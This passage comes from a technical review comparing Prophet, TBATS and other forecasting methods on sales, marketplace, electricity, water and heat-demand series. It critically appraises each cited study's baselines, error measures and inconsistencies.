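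Such a calculation assumes that costs fall in proportion to the error, which they may not. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a study by Spiliotis and colleagues, which used retail data from the M5 forecasting competition and found that simple methods could do better than complex machine learning models when the goal was to manage inventory. If the retailer knows its costs for shortages and leftover stock, it can simulate the orders that each forecast would have led to and compare the total costs.

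Computing time matters most when a company refits its model every day. According to *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, a model that takes more than 30 minutes to an hour to fit is unlikely to suit daily electricity markets. The paper also argues that a method that takes minutes should be more accurate than every established method, while one that takes seconds only has to be more accurate than other fast methods.

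The retailer should add up the time each method takes for all its series, including tuning and refitting, because the network is not always slower. In the test on 300 Australian households described earlier, the neural network took less than a tenth as long as TBATS. For a company with thousands of series, a network that only matches TBATS in accuracy could still be the better choice.

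## Results on sales, web traffic and other business series

Taylor and Letham compared Prophet and TBATS on one business series, the daily count of Facebook events. Three later studies of business data each ran only one of the two methods, so most of the evidence on how the methods compare is indirect.

### The Facebook events series

With its default settings, Prophet had a lower MAPE than TBATS, automatic ARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing and the seasonal naive forecast at every horizon up to 180 days.

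Three of those four competing methods did not model a yearly pattern. The seasonal naive forecast repeated the last week, so a forecast made between Christmas and New Year would have extended the holiday dip into June. Exponential smoothing also followed only the weekly pattern, and automatic ARIMA captured no seasonality. ARIMA can include seasonal variables, but Taylor and Letham left them out because they make fitting very slow and require expertise that many analysts lack. A stronger simple baseline would have repeated the value from 364 days earlier, which falls on the same weekday and within two days of the same date.

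TBATS included a yearly pattern but often had too little data to estimate it. The first of the nine quarterly forecasts used one year of history, and the next three used less than two years. Prophet included a yearly pattern despite having the same data. Prophet's current version would leave that pattern out of the early forecasts by default, so repeating the test with today's defaults might give a different result.

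Prophet also erred, missing a recent change of trend at the last of the three dates that Taylor and Letham illustrate. It followed the new trend once they added three more months of data.

Prophet can work well on a large daily total with strong weekly and yearly cycles, but this result comes from a single Facebook series, which is too little evidence to tell how often Prophet would outperform other methods on other series. Taylor and Letham designed Prophet for analysts to adjust, but had only anecdotal evidence that such adjustments improve accuracy.

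### Last of 25 methods on a marketplace

The largest test of Prophet on business data gave the opposite result. Islam and Mohammed work for Field Nation, a marketplace where companies hire technicians for on-site jobs. Their data cover each business customer's monthly spending from January 2021 to July 2026. Of the 5,779 customers, 1,887 had enough history on at least one test date to meet the 13-month minimum of the company's forecasting system.

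Islam and Mohammed forecast six months ahead from eight dates spaced three months apart, which gave 11,516 customer forecasts per method. They compared 25 methods, including six foundation models, two global neural networks and several methods for customers who buy only occasionally. TBATS was not among them. They ranked the methods by root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), which is like MASE but uses squared errors instead of absolute errors.

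| Place | Method | Mean RMSSE | Median RMSSE | Mean MASE | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepAR† | 0.806 | 0.523 | 0.932 | 10.44 |
| 3 | TimesFM 2.5 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.926 | 10.43 |
| 7 | Three-month weighted average | 0.850 | 0.571 | 0.988 | 10.76 |
| 14 | Automatic exponential smoothing | 0.879 | 0.586 | 1.035 | 11.65 |
| 21 | MSTL | 0.964 | 0.691 | 1.116 | 15.11 |
| 23 | Field Nation's own method | 1.090 | 0.794 | 1.216 | 16.84 |
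| 24 | Seasonal naive | 1.100 | 0.830 | 1.235 | 17.71 |
| 25 | Prophet† | 1.231 | 0.885 | 1.426 | 18.02 |

The dagger marks methods that need more history than some customers had. Prophet, DeepAR and two others have scores for only 10,341 of the 11,516 forecasts, so their averages are not strictly comparable with those of the other methods.

The 1,175 forecasts that Prophet skipped do not explain its last place. Even if the seasonal naive forecast had made no error on those, its mean RMSSE on the others would be 1.100 × 11,516/10,341, or 1.225, which is still below Prophet's 1.231. Every other method without a dagger has a lower overall mean than the seasonal naive forecast, so the same calculation would leave it further ahead of Prophet.

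The mean ranks use only the forecasts that all 25 methods made. Prophet and the seasonal naive forecast differ by 0.31 in mean rank, less than the 0.37 that Islam and Mohammed's Nemenyi test requires for a significant difference. Prophet's mean rank is 1.18 worse than that of the company's own method, which repeats last year's value for the same month and adjusts it for recent growth. That difference remains significant under a stricter version of the test, which uses one forecast date per customer and requires a difference of 0.92.

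On these data, the three-month weighted average, which models neither trend nor seasonality, had a mean RMSSE 31% lower than Prophet's. That reduction was about 90% as large as the reduction from DeepAR, a neural network.

Projecting a yearly pattern seems to have made forecasts worse overall. The five lowest-ranked methods were Prophet, the seasonal naive forecast, Field Nation's method, MSTL and a method called "Seasonal trend". All five normally project a yearly pattern, which is hard to estimate from a few years of one customer's spending.

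Islam and Mohammed do not list the settings they used, but Prophet's defaults would make this problem worse. With at least two years of monthly data, the defaults can give Prophet 48 parameters, 20 of them for the yearly pattern, while no customer had more than 61 monthly observations on any forecast date. A level and 11 seasonal coefficients can reproduce any 12 monthly values, so monthly data cannot use all 20 coefficients, and the default prior barely restrains them. Fewer seasonal coefficients might have improved Prophet's result.

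### How evaluation choices changed the ranking

Islam and Mohammed mainly study how much a ranking depends on how a researcher sets up the test. Their example is Field Nation's own method, which ranked 23rd of 25 for individual customers but second of 19 for the company's total revenue, where no method was significantly better. The total is easier to forecast because customers' ups and downs partly cancel out. It changes by 7% of its average level in a typical month, compared with 32% for the median customer.

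The two tests also differed in their methods, dates and error measures. With the same 19 methods and eight dates in both, Field Nation's method still ranked second on the total and 17th across customers. It ranked first on the total when the error measure was RMSSE.

To see where the change happens, Islam and Mohammed sorted all the customers by size, divided them into groups and forecast each group's total:

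| Number of groups | Customers per group | Rank of Field Nation's method (of 19) | Groups with smooth demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 | 1,156 | 12 | 57% |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 51% |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 50% |
| 625 | 9 | 17 | 27% |

These places are based on mean rank, which puts Field Nation's method fifth on the total instead of second. Most of the fall occurs at the first split, when each group still has more than a thousand customers.

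Prophet was among the 19 methods, but only Field Nation's method has a reported rank on the total. Both methods project a yearly pattern, so Prophet may also do better on the total than on individual customers. Its last place on individual customers is therefore not a good reason for a retailer to reject it for forecasting total sales.

Other choices affected the rankings less. Weighting customers by their spending moved Field Nation's method from 23rd to 20th. Doubling the horizon to 12 months, in a test that left out one slow foundation model, moved no method by more than three places, and Prophet stayed in the bottom four of 24.

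The number of errors in a significance test had a larger effect. Islam and Mohammed found no method significantly better than Field Nation's when they ran a Diebold-Mariano test on the total, with 126 errors per method, but they found 19 when they ran it across customers, with 66,068. Shocks that hit many customers at once could have exaggerated the second result, so they averaged the differences within each month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly values. All 19 methods remained significantly better.

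The ranking changed again when Islam and Mohammed compared the methods by the quality of their prediction intervals, which were built from each method's own past errors. The correlation between this ranking and the ranking by point accuracy was 0.39, and only 0.02 for customers with intermittent demand. Because every method got the same kind of interval, this comparison does not test the intervals that Prophet computes from simulated trend changes.

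Islam and Mohammed also tested a rule that averages the forecasts of the three methods with the lowest past errors for each customer. It reduced the mean RMSSE by 23.5% compared with Field Nation's method. Using DeepAR for nearly every customer reduced it almost as much, so choosing methods separately for each customer added little.

### A retail series and a share price

Shapiro and Panvelwala (2026), in *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework*, found that Prophet was the best method for daily total sales at a group of stores and the worst for Tesla's daily closing share price. The sales series runs from 2013 to 2017, with 1,826 observations, and the Tesla series runs from 2015 to 2024, with 2,609. Shapiro and Panvelwala held back the last year of each series and forecast all of it from a single date.

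Prophet used a linear trend, weekly and yearly patterns, US holidays and the default changepoint prior scale of 0.05. The other methods were several ARIMA models and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest's inputs included the values from 1, 7, 30 and 365 days earlier, the weekday and the month. All the methods worked with logarithms, so the RMSEs below are on the log scale.

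| Method | Retail sales | Tesla share price |
|---|---|---|
| Prophet | 0.121 | 0.098 |
| Random forest | 0.269 | 0.075 |
| ARIMA, automatic choice | 0.274 | 0.064 |
| ARIMA with weekly seasonality | 0.312 | – |
| ARIMA(2,1,2) | 0.350 | 0.064 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) | 0.343 | 0.064 |

On the retail series, Prophet's RMSE was 55% lower than the random forest's, which was the second-best method. Prophet's mean absolute error of 0.091 on the log scale corresponds to roughly 9% of sales. The paper also reports a MAPE of 1.33% for Prophet, but this is a percentage of the logarithm of sales, so it makes the forecast look about seven times as accurate as it was.

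As in the Facebook test, most of the rival models did not include a yearly pattern. None of the ARIMA models did, although they had to forecast a full year of seasonal sales. Among the rivals, only the random forest could use the month and last year's value. Shapiro and Panvelwala did not test a seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing or TBATS. The result confirms that including a yearly pattern improves forecasts of this series, but it does not show that Prophet estimates the pattern better than other methods would.

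A share price has no comparable calendar pattern. The ARIMA models start from the latest price and predict little change over a long horizon. Prophet extends its fitted trend and adds weekly and yearly effects. Its RMSE was about 53% higher than that of the ARIMA models.

All nine differences between Prophet and its rivals were significant at the 1% level in Diebold-Mariano tests, but these tests probably overstate the evidence. Each method made only one year-long forecast per series, so its daily errors are far from independent. The paper describes an adjustment for correlated errors, but its printed code uses the setting for one-step forecasts, which omits it.

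The interval results are also doubtful. Shapiro and Panvelwala report that Prophet's 95% intervals contained 83.8% of the retail values, and they conclude that the intervals were too narrow. But the settings they list leave the interval width at Prophet's default of 80%. If they used those settings, the coverage was close to its target.

Several details of the data and models do not fit the paper's description:

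- The Tesla series has exactly as many observations as there were weekdays in those ten years, although US stock exchanges close on several weekdays each year.
- The paper gives 15 December 2024 as the download date for data that run to 31 December.
- The lowest daily retail total is 316.51 units, but a sum of units sold should be a whole number.
- The automatic ARIMA models have up to three moving-average terms, while the printed search allows at most two.

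Readers therefore cannot reproduce the results exactly from the published code and description. Both results fit what is known about Prophet, but they add little independent evidence.

### The Monash archive

Most of the published evidence on TBATS for business series comes from the *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021), a public collection of datasets. Its 2021 tables cover seven methods, not including Prophet, on 20 datasets. The researchers ran TBATS only on weekly and hourly data and used ordinary exponential smoothing and ARIMA for the rest. The later published version has 25 datasets.

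Each method forecast each series once, from the end of its training data. The table below gives mean MASE, with the median in brackets. Pooled regression is a single linear regression on past values, fitted to all the series in a dataset.

| Dataset | Series | Simple exponential smoothing | TBATS | Pooled regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic, hourly | 862 | 1.922 (1.817) | 2.482 (1.380) | 1.281 (1.228) |
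| Electricity use, hourly | 321 | 4.544 (4.766) | 3.690 (2.300) | 2.912 (2.878) |
| M4 competition, hourly | 414 | 11.607 (3.685) | 2.663 (1.873) | 1.662 (1.010) |
| M4 competition, weekly | 359 | 0.587 (0.441) | 0.504 (0.365) | 0.481 (0.392) |
| Cash withdrawals, weekly | 111 | 0.903 (0.781) | 0.872 (0.827) | 0.854 (0.781) |

Pooled regression had a lower mean error than TBATS on all five datasets. It is a global method but not a neural network, so these results show that training on many series can help even with a very simple model.

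TBATS compares better on median error than on mean error. On electricity use, its median MASE was 20% lower than that of pooled regression, while its mean was 27% higher. This suggests that TBATS did well on the typical customer but failed badly on a minority. Similarly, on road traffic, TBATS had a higher mean error than simple exponential smoothing, which has no seasonality, but a clearly lower median error. A trend that keeps climbing for all 168 hours of the forecast could cause such failures.

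Memory limits also affected the comparison on electricity and traffic. The regression could use only about a day of past values, so it had no direct information about the same hour a week earlier. The archive also included a Fourier regression with ARIMA errors, which had a higher mean error than TBATS on all five datasets. This was not a fair test of the Fourier regression, because it had only one sine-cosine pair, too few for a day with two peaks.

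The tables do not include a seasonal naive forecast, so they do not show whether TBATS, with its mean MASE of 3.690 on electricity, was more accurate than repeating the last season's values.

The archive also contains daily visits to 145,063 Wikipedia pages, from a competition to forecast web traffic 59 days ahead. Facebook demonstrates Prophet on this kind of data, but the 2021 tables have no Prophet or TBATS results for these series. ARIMA had the lowest mean MASE, at 0.890, followed by simple exponential smoothing at 0.924. The automatic version of exponential smoothing, which can add a trend and seasonality, scored 1.231. Many of the pages have days with no recorded visits, and a seasonal model can fit noise in such series.

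### Later results on the same data

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (*ARIMA_PLUS*, 2025) tested Google's forecasting tool for its BigQuery database on 42 datasets from the archive. They report that the tool was more accurate overall than TBATS, Prophet and several neural networks, but they took the other methods' scores from the archive instead of rerunning the methods.

ARIMA_PLUS is a local method. It removes holiday effects, outliers and seasonal patterns in turn, fits an ARIMA model to what remains, and adds the seasonal and holiday effects back. Its MASE was 0.964 on hourly traffic and 1.074 on the hourly M4 data, about 60% below the 2021 means for TBATS. On the weekly data, the improvement was only 3% for M4 and 6% for cash withdrawals.

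For hourly electricity, Cheng and colleagues report a MASE of 1.358 and list a horizon of 48 hours. This score is not comparable with the 3.690 for TBATS, because the 2021 archive used a horizon of 168 hours.

The large gains on traffic and M4 suggest that the 2021 TBATS scores are easy for a new method to beat on hourly data. A local method beat them by a wide margin, so beating them by a similar margin with a neural network doesn't show that a neural network was necessary.

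*Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers* (2024), which introduced the foundation model Moirai, also uses the archive. It compares three versions of Moirai with TBATS and other methods, but not with Prophet. The paper calls this an in-distribution test, meaning that Moirai had already trained on earlier data from the same collections. TBATS also trains on the earlier part of each series, so the comparison is reasonable for a utility that can train on its own data. It is weaker evidence of how Moirai would perform on series from a new source.

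### The M4 and M5 competitions

Neither Prophet nor TBATS was an official benchmark in the M4 or M5 forecasting competitions. However, TBATS was one of nine methods combined in M4's second-placed entry, FFORMA by Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues, which weighted the methods according to the features of each series. That result does not show how TBATS would have done alone. The Monash archive later included results for TBATS alone on the hourly and weekly M4 data, which make up less than 1% of the competition's 100,000 series.

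M5 used 30,490 series of daily sales of individual products at ten Walmart stores. Many products sell nothing on most days. The leading entries were global models, which beat the benchmarks by only a few percent on individual products but by much more on the totals.

Islam and Mohammed checked their finding on the M5 data. They summed the daily sales by month and compared a seasonal baseline like Field Nation's with six other simple methods. The baseline ranked first on the company total but last across individual products. When they added five foundation models, it fell to second on the total and remained last across products. A form of exponential smoothing was still the best method for individual products, slightly ahead of TimesFM.

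### Why Prophet wins on some series and loses on others

| Series | Training history | Result for Prophet |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook events, daily total | 1 to 3 years | Best of 5 |
| Retail sales, daily total | 4 years | Best of 6 |
| Tesla share price, daily | 9 years | Worst of 5 |
| Marketplace customers, monthly | At most 61 months | Worst of 25 |

Prophet performed best on the two daily totals with strong weekly and yearly cycles. It had hundreds of observations or more to estimate those cycles from. The Tesla result suggests that a long history is not enough without such cycles.

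Two other explanations fit Prophet's wins equally well. Most of the competing methods in those tests did not model a yearly pattern, so other methods that do might have matched Prophet. Both series were also totals, and Field Nation's simple seasonal method did well on totals too. None of the four tests separates the effect of a long history from that of adding up many customers or products.

The marketplace losses probably have more to do with short histories and changing levels than with intermittent demand. Islam and Mohammed sorted their forecasts by how often each customer bought and how much the amounts varied. Only 5% fell in the intermittent class, where purchases are infrequent but similar in size. Field Nation's method ranked 22nd of 25 even for smooth customers, who buy regularly and in similar amounts. The best method's error was 24% lower than Field Nation's for smooth customers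 and 17% lower for intermittent ones, so intermittent demand did not widen the gap. Prophet has no separate scores for these classes, but it also relies on a yearly pattern, as Field Nation's method does.

The success of the three-month average suggests that changing levels are the main problem. If a customer doubles its spending in March and stays at that level, the average reflects most of the increase by June. Prophet fits sudden level changes poorly, so it may start its next forecast too low or extend the rise as if it were a lasting trend.

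Islam and Mohammed found support for this account when they repeated their test on 304 monthly series of Australian tourism, which have strong seasonal patterns and few sudden changes. The seasonal baseline still ranked last of seven methods across the individual series, but only one of the other six was significantly better, compared with all six on the M5 products.

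## Results on electricity, gas, water and heat demand

Utility demand resembles the daily retail totals on which Prophet did well. Utilities usually have years of data, and demand has daily, weekly and yearly cycles. But demand also depends on temperature, which TBATS cannot take as an input, and each hour's demand is close to the previous hour's, a relationship Prophet does not model.

The daily pattern of demand depends on the day of the week and the time of year. In a town with electric heating and air conditioning, load may peak in the morning and evening in January but in the afternoon in July. Prophet's single daily shape would be a mixture of the two patterns unless the analyst defines separate winter and summer shapes, while TBATS can move gradually from one to the other. Moving holidays such as Eid interrupt the daily, weekly and yearly cycles, which favours Prophet over TBATS because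 Prophet accepts a list of holiday dates.

### What to expect at each horizon

Suppose a forecaster knows a town's calendar pattern exactly, and weather makes the actual load deviate from it with a standard deviation of 50 megawatts. If deviations h hours apart have a correlation of 0.98^h, a method that uses the latest deviation to forecast h hours ahead has an error with a standard deviation of 50 × √(1 − 0.98^(2h)) megawatts. With a fixed curve like Prophet's, the standard deviation of the error is 50 megawatts at every horizon.

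| Hours ahead | Fixed curve | Method that uses the latest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 6 | 50 | 23 |
| 24 | 50 | 39 |
| 168 | 50 | 50 |

TBATS uses recent deviations through its level and ARMA errors, so it should forecast one hour ahead far more accurately than Prophet. A temperature input adds little at this horizon because the latest load already reflects the current weather.

In forecasts one day ahead, the advantage shrinks to about a fifth, and tomorrow's weather matters more. If a weather forecast explained 80% of the variance of the deviations, the error would fall from 50 megawatts to 50 × √0.2, or about 22. A regression that includes temperature should therefore beat both Prophet and TBATS.

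For forecasts one month ahead, recent deviations no longer help, and weather forecasts are hardly better than the average for the season. The yearly pattern and the holidays matter most, which favours Prophet if it has several years of data. If load falls by about 3 megawatts a day after the winter peak, as in the earlier example, the forecast from a TBATS model with no yearly period and no trend will be about 100 megawatts too high after one month. With a yearly period, TBATS should be competitive except on holidays.

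In forecasts one year ahead, errors in the growth rate add up, so a damped trend in TBATS may be safer than Prophet's straight-line trend. Neither method can predict a new factory or data centre.

### Texas load without weather inputs

*Time Series Foundation Models for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware* (Simeone, 2026) tested Prophet on total hourly demand in ERCOT, the grid that carries about 90% of Texas's load. It compared Prophet with a seasonal ARIMA model with a daily period, a seasonal naive forecast that repeats the value from the same hour one week earlier, and four foundation models. No method received weather data.

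Simeone refitted Prophet and ARIMA for every forecast, using histories of different lengths. The table shows the MASE for forecasts of the next 24 hours. Each figure is an average over 21 forecasts, seven each from summer 2023, the winter of 2022–23 and the first pandemic spring.

| Hours of history | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2.0 | Seasonal ARIMA | Prophet | Same hour last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
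| 24 | 0.659 | 1.304 | 15.1 | over 74 | 0.591 |
| 168 | 0.423 | 0.534 | 2.35 | 1.20 | 0.667 |
| 336 | 0.389 | 0.467 | 1.23 | 0.78 | 0.689 |
| 1,024 | 0.348 | 0.378 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.734 |
| 2,048 | 0.334 | 0.307 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.749 |

Simeone stresses how poorly Prophet performs with one day of history, but a utility rarely has so little data. By default, Prophet leaves out the weekly pattern until it has two weeks of data, so Simeone seems to have turned it on manually. The bottom row, with 2,048 hours of history, is more informative. Prophet's error there was 19% lower than that of the same-hour-last-week forecast, and Moirai 2.0's was 59% lower.

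Seasonal ARIMA closed about four-fifths of the gap between Prophet and Moirai 2.0, without pretraining or a weekly cycle. This suggests that Prophet lost mainly because it ignores recent errors. *Hybrid Prophet NAR Model for Short Term Electricity Load Forecast* (2025) also supports this explanation. It combined Prophet with an autoregressive neural network and reduced Prophet's errors on Malaysian load by about 21 to 86%.

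With 336 hours of data, Prophet had a MASE of 0.78, worse than the 0.689 of the same-hour-last-week forecast. Simeone concludes that Prophet becomes a reasonable baseline with that much data, but treats a MASE of 1 as the score of the same-hour-last-week forecast.

Contrary to the expectations above, Prophet's accuracy fell proportionally more than most rivals' when Simeone extended the horizon from a day to a week. The trend may be responsible. With 512 hours of history, Prophet's last candidate changepoint comes about 102 hours before the end, so four days of warming weather can set the slope for the following week. A flat trend would have been safer.

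The dataset covers five years, but the longest history tested was 85 days, so Prophet could not learn a yearly pattern or the effect of a recurring holiday. In tests with 512 hours of history, its MASE rose from 0.653 in a normal summer to 1.224 over the holidays, while Chronos-2's rose from 0.329 to 0.864. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, Prophet's MASE was 1.498 and Chronos-2's was 0.879. A temperature input might have helped both models during the storm.

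Prophet's 90% intervals contained only 70% of the outcomes, compared with 95% for Chronos-2. Prophet was also slower, taking 0.7 seconds per forecast on a laptop compared with 0.09 seconds for Chronos-2. These times exclude the pretraining of Chronos-2, which its developer carried out.

Some of Simeone's figures conflict. For 512 hours of history, the table gives both Prophet and ARIMA a MASE of 0.68, while the text gives 0.55 and 0.52. The abstract reports that the best foundation models reduced the seasonal naive error by 47% with 2,048 hours of history, but the table implies reductions of 55 to 59% for the three best. The stated MASE formula also cannot produce a score from 24 hours of history, because it needs values a week apart. The ranking with long histories is probably more reliable than the exact margins.

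Simeone did not test whether the foundation models' training data included the Texas load data. It may have, because all the test periods ended before the models were released.

### How much the simple forecast matters

The same hour last week is not always the best simple forecast of load. ChandraMohan (2026), in *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models*, compared two Chronos models with several alternatives on eight hourly series: three zones of Tetouan, Morocco, three electricity meters in Portugal, total demand in Victoria, Australia, and one French household. The study included neither Prophet nor TBATS, and no method received weather data.

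The simple forecasts repeated the previous day's values, repeated the previous week's values, averaged the two with a tuned weight, or switched between them by weekday. For each series and quarter, ChandraMohan chose the one with the lowest error over 42 days and tested it on a later 42 days. The table shows the median reduction in MAE from using a Chronos model instead.

| Model and simple forecast | One day ahead | One week ahead |
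|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt against last week | 36.1% | 17.3% |
| Chronos-Bolt against the chosen forecast | 18.4% | 11.9% |
| Chronos-2 against last week | 39.0% | 18.7% |
| Chronos-2 against the chosen forecast | 23.4% | 15.3% |

In the third Tetouan zone, repeating last week's values gave an MAE of 921 in the final quarter, and the chosen forecast gave 607. Chronos-2's MAE was 523, which is 43% lower than repeating last week's values but only 14% lower than the chosen forecast.

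The one-day medians imply that the chosen forecast typically had an error about a fifth lower than a forecast that repeats last week's values. In Texas, Prophet beat that baseline by a similar margin. If a blend of yesterday's and last week's values worked as well there, Prophet would have had almost no advantage over a method that takes one line of code.

Choosing a forecast based on past data can also lead to larger errors. In the first Tetouan zone, the chosen forecast had an MAE of 866 in the same quarter, compared with 814 for last week's values. Reporting both forecasts is safer.

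Percentage gains can mislead without the absolute error, as one Portuguese meter shows. In 99.4% of hours, its reading exactly equalled the reading a week earlier, so repeating last week's values gave almost no error. Even a small error from Chronos was therefore an enormous percentage loss against that baseline.

ChandraMohan warns that the Portuguese data may overlap with the models' pretraining data, so Chronos's advantage on those meters may not hold on a utility's private data. The 60 comparisons came from only eight series, some of them closely related.

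Holidays need a different simple forecast. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) reuses the load from the same hour of the most recent day of the same type. The three types are workdays, Saturdays, and Sundays or holidays. A public holiday on a Tuesday is therefore forecast from the most recent Sunday or holiday instead of an ordinary Tuesday. TBATS could be less accurate than this rule on such days.

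### Household meters in Erbil

A single household's electricity demand is harder to forecast than a town's, because there are no other homes to average out the effects of trips, visitors and heaters left on overnight. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, compared 24 model configurations on daily readings from 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. Each configuration was used to forecast up to 30 days ahead from 48 weekly dates between June 2024 and May 2025.

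These Iraqi household meter data are an unusually clean test of foundation models. Neupane thinks the models were almost certainly not trained on them, and the dataset became public only in May 2026.

The table shows each method's MASE relative to that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeated the values from the same weekday of the previous week. The figures are geometric means across the homes, and the table covers only methods without weather inputs.

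| Method | Day 1 | Days 1–7 | Days 1–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.746 | 0.780 | 0.810 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.755 | 0.780 | 0.807 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.763 | 0.791 | 0.824 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.765 | 0.790 | 0.825 |
| N-HiTS, trained on the homes | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

Chronos-2 was the best method one day ahead, but its error was only 2% lower than that of exponential smoothing. Over the first week, Chronos-2 had an error of 5.53 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with 5.60 for exponential smoothing and 7.05 for the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats last week's values. Exponential smoothing, an ordinary local method, therefore achieved almost all of Chronos-2's improvement over the seasonal naive forecast.

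Neupane tested neither Prophet nor TBATS. The most similar method to TBATS in the test was exponential smoothing. On daily data with one weekly cycle, TBATS would add little to it beyond a transformation, ARMA errors and harmonics, so the two would probably have been similarly accurate. Prophet might have done worse at short horizons, because the level of household use drifted slowly and recent use was a strong predictor. But demand also had a strong yearly cycle, with January 27% above the average and July 22% below, which could have helped Prophet over 30 days.

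Weather inputs did not improve any model that Neupane ran both with and without them. Chronos-2's error over the first week rose from 5.53 to 5.65 kilowatt-hours, and N-HiTS's rose from 5.66 to 6.31. But the weather record appears faulty. On 68% of dates, at least one temperature value exactly matched the value on two or more other dates. These dates formed three blocks of about a year each, and the last covered nearly the whole test period. Someone probably filled gaps by copying one year's weather. The test therefore cannot show how much accurate temperatures would help.

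### Results with weather inputs

The clearest favourable result for Prophet on electricity load comes from a year-long forecast of daily peaks. In *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting*, Debnath, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used seven years of data from Dominion Energy, the main electric utility in Northern Virginia, and kept the last 365 days for testing. Only the regression and machine-learning methods received the daily peak temperature, which they used alongside past loads and calendar variables.

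| Method | Temperature input | MAPE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | No | – | 2,145 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | No | 10.4% | 1,960 |
| Prophet | No | 8.1% | 1,555 |
| Linear regression | Yes | 8.0% | 1,484 |
| Random forest | Yes | 7.1% | 1,314 |
| LightGBM | Yes | 6.5% | 1,184 |

LightGBM builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Debnath and colleagues give no MAPE for the seasonal naive forecast, but they report that LightGBM improved on it by 42.4%, which implies a seasonal naive MAPE of about 11.3%. They do not state whether that forecast repeated the previous week or the previous year.

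Prophet's MAE was 28% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's and 21% lower than seasonal ARIMA's. The linear regression, which used temperature and past loads, was only 5% better than Prophet. This fits the expectation that Prophet does better when the yearly cycle matters more than yesterday's error.

LightGBM's MAE was 24% lower than Prophet's, but a planner may not get that advantage in practice. Debnath and colleagues do not say whether the test used observed daily temperatures, which a planner would not know a year ahead, or whether the past loads included values from the test year. Either would have given LightGBM an unfair advantage.

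Past data may also be a poor guide to Dominion's future load. The utility has about 25 gigawatts of connection requests from data centres and other large customers, with projected dates through 2031. Neither a trend fitted to past peaks nor a temperature input can account for these requests, so a planner would have to add the expected connections separately.

Debnath and colleagues used the forecasts to decide when Dominion could take power lines out of service for construction. Planning with daily peaks instead of one monthly peak raised the share of requested outages that could go ahead in full from 22% to 65% for January 2027. They did not repeat this with Prophet's forecasts, so it is unclear whether LightGBM's lower error would have changed any decisions.

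For the next day, weather forecasts are available and matter more. *EnergyBench* (2026) publishes live forecasts for European electricity markets before the bidding deadline, so the models cannot have seen the outcomes in pretraining. Over the first 32 days in six market zones, a foundation model had about half the error with the weather information available at the deadline as it had without it. The benchmark also covers wind and solar power, which depend more directly on the weather, so the gain for load alone may be smaller.

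*EnergyBench* also compares foundation models with the forecasts that grid operators publish before the deadline. For load, the best single foundation models had 4 to 6% more error than the operators' forecasts. A utility with access to an operator's forecast should therefore include it in any comparison, because a new method that beats Prophet by 30% may still be less accurate than the operator.

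A local method can also improve the operator's forecast. *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (2023) predicts the operator's next errors from its past ones and uses these predictions to correct the published forecast. The correction needs no weather data of its own. TBATS without its Box-Cox transformation could also predict the errors if they have daily and weekly cycles.

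### Water, gas and heat

Prophet has forecast one city's water demand well. In *Univariate Long-Term Municipal Water Demand Forecasting*, VanBerlo, Ross and Hsia (2021) used past consumption alone to forecast total consumption in London, Canada. They chose Prophet over linear regression and recurrent and convolutional neural networks. Prophet's MAPE averaged 2.51% over five rounds of cross-validation. They also valued its readable components and its ability to handle missing data.

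The result fits the pattern for long forecasts of a large total. Total water use in a city may change little from one week or year to the next, so the 2.51% error is hard to judge without the error of a seasonal naive forecast on the same data. The test also predates the current foundation models.

The evidence on gas is less direct. *Deep Causal Learning to Explain and Quantify The Geo-Tension's Impact* (2024) uses Prophet and a recurrent neural network to study natural gas demand. It cites a comparison in which Prophet beat seasonal ARIMA and two neural networks on monthly peak energy demand, and another study in which Prophet did well over longer periods. Both findings are consistent with the Dominion result, but results on monthly peaks are weak evidence of how well Prophet would forecast the next day's gas use during a cold spell.

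For district heating, which pipes hot water or steam to many buildings, *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) examines two foundation models that were not trained on the local network. Outdoor temperature drives most space heating, so a regression on temperature would be a fair local baseline. Prophet with a temperature regressor would also be reasonable, especially if the analyst corrects for its recent errors. Plain TBATS would probably forecast the next hour well but do badly on the next day if the temperature changes sharply.

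### Why few studies include TBATS

Simeone, ChandraMohan, Neupane, and Debnath et al. report no results for TBATS, even though its inventors designed it partly for electricity demand. Two likely reasons are that it takes a long time to fit and that it cannot take temperature as an input, which Puindi and Silva consider a disadvantage for short-term forecasting.

Neither reason fully explains why TBATS is absent from tests without weather data. Simeone made 336 forecasts with each method. At the 25 seconds per series that Bandara and colleagues reported, TBATS would have taken a little over two hours. Neupane used the StatsForecast library, which includes an automatic version of TBATS. Researchers may prefer ARIMA and exponential smoothing because more readers know them.

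Omitting TBATS matters most for the Texas test, where seasonal ARIMA came close to the foundation models with only a daily cycle. TBATS could have modeled the weekly cycle as well, which might have narrowed the remaining gap. However, it occasionally failed badly on the Monash electricity data, so it could have done poorly here too.

In Nixtla's tutorial on hourly load, MSTL, a similar local method, had a MASE about 35% lower than the seasonal naive forecast. This is weak evidence, because the test covered a single 24-hour period and Nixtla develops the software.

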